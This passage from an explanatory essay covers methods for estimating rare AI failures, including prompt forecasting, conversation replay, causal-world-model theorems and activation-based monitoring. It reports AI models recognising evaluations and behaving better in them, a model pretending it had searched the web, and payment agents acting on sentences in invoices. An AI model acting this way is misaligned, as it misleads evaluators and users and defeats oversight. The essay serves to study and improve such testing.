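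Test prompts can differ greatly from what users write. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from real users, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This shows that the collections don't represent ordinary use. They may still represent deliberate attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

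Even when each attempt in use is just like those in the tests, people may make many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI agent that might be able to complete a dangerous four-step task. Testers start it ten times at each step, and it fails every time. They want to be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of finishing the whole task in use is at most 1%. These 40 failures support that claim for at least 169 single-step attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

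The same calculation could apply to a forger who needs four separate tricks to get money out of the payment agent. How many attempts he can make, and whether he has to start again after each failure, matter as much as the agent's test record. The result also requires that no step is more likely to succeed in use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the *transport assumption* and point out that the tests do not check it.

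### Forecasting rare failures

A test record with no failures contains more information than the rule of three uses. Two prompts may both have produced good replies, even though one had a 2% chance of producing a bad reply and the other had almost none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*, and they use these probabilities to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

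Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt, from the model's own next-word probabilities or from many sampled replies.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set.

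An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts causes a failure 0.03% of the time, and the worst of 1,000 causes one 1.8% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −8 and −4, so the logarithm halved when the number of prompts grew tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will cause a failure about 14% of the time (a logarithm of −2), and the worst of 100,000 about 37% of the time (a logarithm of −1). Testing each of the first 1,000 prompts once would most likely have shown no failures, but testing each of 100,000 once would probably show several.

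Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried for those requests, 72% were that close. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they reassure the developer. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

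A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, so we can't tell from it whether the first failure is likely to come after ten thousand requests or ten million. The forecasts depend on the ten worst prompts in the test, so an unusual sample can distort them. They also assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, so the method would miss the habit system's failures if every test letter matched its request.

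Another approach is to test more heavily where failures are likely and then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling, which statisticians call *importance sampling*. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this on school mathematics problems that current models almost always solve. On one type of problem, it estimates failure rates of 0.025% for a small OpenAI model and 0.061% for a model from Alibaba, a difference too small for an ordinary test of a few hundred questions to detect. Where a model never failed, the paper gives an upper bound of 0.00053% for an evaluation size of one million. The rule of three, which uses 95% confidence, would give 0.0003%, and the paper's figure matches the same formula at 99.5% confidence.

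### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI made their tests resemble real use by building them from people's conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each kind was their forecast of its rate after the new model's release.

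The work used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the actual rates in use. Across 60 forecasts for three of the models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

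The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as replaying conversations. Replaying was better mainly where rates had changed, and came closer in 8 of 11 such cases. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to fixable differences between the replay software and the real product's software, rather than to changes in what people asked.

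The method can't find failures too rare to appear in the sample. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The method also reproduces only requests people have already made. If an office's requests had always matched its letters, there would be no clashes to replay. The company could add clashes by keeping the real letters and changing the requests, which would test sensitivity in realistic surroundings.

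### When the system can tell a test from real use

All these methods assume that the system behaves in a test as it would in the same situation outside one. The tester chooses which situations to treat as alike, but the system may respond to a difference she didn't think mattered. This can happen without anything like a motive to deceive. Suppose the assistant follows the request when a letter is short and neatly typed, but copies the letter's language when it is long or badly scanned. If every test letter is short and neatly typed, the tester thinks she is sampling situations close to ordinary use, but the assistant uses a different method for letters unlike hers.

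A more serious possibility is that a system recognises tests and behaves better in them. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified between 98.9% and 100% of records from various standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of records of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference may not act on it. If it did, more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the failures would all occur outside them. The upper bound given by the rule of three would keep falling as the model passed more tests, but it wouldn't apply to the failure rate in use.

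In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) set a strict standard in which a check should accept an observation only if every possible world that matches it is acceptable. A clean test record alone doesn't meet this standard, because it matches both a world where the assistant always follows requests and one where it follows them only in tests. The standard may be too strict for choosing a translation assistant, since hardly any evidence about people or machines would meet it, but it shows what further evidence would have to rule out. Replayed conversations help, because GPT-5.2 classified them as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations.

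Some situations are too dangerous to test. The writer Joe Carlsmith discusses AI systems that could cause a catastrophe if they ignored their instructions at the wrong moment. Confidence in such a system has to come from its behaviour in situations where a failure would be harmless. Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless in principle. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although Bob has never had one. He thinks the inference from safe situations to dangerous ones becomes much easier if an AI system follows instructions in the safe ones and isn't doing so merely to mislead its testers. Even then, something new in the dangerous situation might change its behaviour.

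### Good performance and models of the world

People trust Bob in new situations because they think they understand what produces his behaviour. Two theorems similarly show that an artificial agent that does well in enough different circumstances must have learned how its world works.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved the first in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). A *causal model* specifies which things influence which others, and with what probabilities. Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision and gets a score, and it has three main premises:

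- The decision affects the score directly, but not the other facts that the score depends on. A weather forecast is like this, since it doesn't change the weather.
- No single way of deciding is best in all circumstances.
- The agent's average score stays close to the best possible under a very wide range of shifts, which include changes to each of the relevant facts and random mixtures of such changes.

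For almost all problems of this kind, someone who knew how the agent would decide under every shift could work out an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. The closer the agent comes to the best possible score, the more accurate the model.

A system's decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose a system decides each morning whether to water a garden. It scores a point for watering on a dry day or for not watering on a rainy one, so it should water whenever the chance of rain is below 50%. Now suppose an engineer can guarantee rain by using sprinklers, and the system learns that this will happen with probability q. Otherwise the weather is normal. If the system stops watering once q reaches 0.375, an observer can solve q + (1 − q)r = 0.5, where r is the normal chance of rain, and find that the system's decisions fit an r of 20%. The system needs the equivalent of a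 forecast to switch at the right point, even if it is never asked for one.

The first premise excludes most of what AI agents do, because their actions change the world. In a 2025 sequel, Richens and Everitt, with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, cover agents that pursue goals over many steps. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states that the agent can observe fully, fixed probabilities for what each action leads to, and a route from every state to every other. They also assume that the agent receives goals made up of several smaller ones and achieves each goal with close to the best possible probability. One can then estimate the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices, and the estimates improve as the agent becomes more competent and the goals get longer.

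Suppose an agent uploads documents to a website where 30% of uploads succeed. A tester offers it two ways to win: press a green button and then have at most r of the next 100 uploads succeed, or press a red button and then have more than r succeed. An agent that picks the likelier option will press red when r is 29 and green when r is 30. By varying r and finding where the agent's first button press switches from red to green, the tester can estimate the success rate at about 30%. The sequel also proves that this method doesn't work for agents that handle only single-step goals, because such agents could do perfectly well without knowing these probabilities.

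Both theorems show that a model is recoverable from the agent's behaviour, but not that the network stores it in one place or in a form that people could recognise. Their premises are also demanding, since they concern every shift or goal in a very large class. A tester who has seen the agent do well on 1,000 of them can still only apply the rule of three, and can't be sure that the agent would do well on the rest.

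More importantly for instructions, an agent can have an accurate model of the world and still ignore what people ask. In the 2024 theorem, the agent has one fixed measure of success and nobody tells it to do anything. The gardening system could know the exact chance of rain and still water the garden after its owner had told it not to. In the 2025 theorem, the goals work like instructions, but the theorem assumes that the agent pursues whichever goal it receives. That is close to assuming method safety over those goals, with some allowance for error, so the theorem can't be evidence for method safety. The goals are also exact formulas, whereas a user's request may be vague or conflict with the company's instructions.

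The theorems are more useful for predicting failures from gaps in an agent's knowledge. If an agent has a badly wrong idea of how often uploads fail, there must be some long task within its stated range that it will do much worse than it could. A tester who finds such a gap therefore has reason to expect failures before seeing any, and some idea of where to look for them.

### Evidence from inside the system

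Researchers can also study a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing a reply. This could help where the reply alone reveals little, such as when the letter and the request are both in French. The requested language should then influence the heeding system's reply but not the habit system's.

Researchers can look for such an influence by changing the activations and observing the output. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* describes an Anthropic experiment with questions that need two steps, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" A model can answer "8" without writing "spider". When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such questions, replacements of this kind redirected 54% to 70% of answers.

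In the same way, a tester could leave the prompt alone and change "French" to "English" in the network's internal representation of the request. If the reply stayed in French, that would suggest the request wasn't controlling the language, although the tester might instead have changed the wrong pattern of activations. For an ordinary letter, typing "Answer in English" would be much easier. Intervening on activations is more valuable when giving the other instruction would be dangerous or would make the situation look like a test.

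Activations can also show whether a system has recognised a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A more accurate reconstruction means the description must contain more of the original information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

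Evidence from a model's activations can change the result of a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the earlier model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers partly counteracted that recognition inside the model, the rate was roughly 8%. Without access to the activations, the testers might have taken the 0% as evidence that the model was well aligned.

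However, the descriptions are not fully trustworthy. According to the *Paper Highlights* summary, they can contain invented specifics, recurring themes are more dependable, and the results vary with the part of the network researchers examine. A good reconstruction shows that the words carry information about the activations, but individual statements may still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

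Even if the request controls the reply in every case that researchers have examined, another process might take over when a letter is longer or comes from a stranger. Monitoring during real use partly avoids this problem, because it examines the situations that arise instead of extrapolating from tested ones. A monitor could, for instance, stop the payment agent when its activations suggest that it is acting on a sentence in an invoice rather than on its owner's order. But the monitor then has to work in situations where nobody has tested it.

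Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, moved its focus towards such uses over the past year. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but has made more progress in translating activations into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. In December 2026, the team judged that these monitors were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A company could use one as an extra alarm on its payment agent, but it would still need to limit what the agent can pay and have a person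 approve large transfers.
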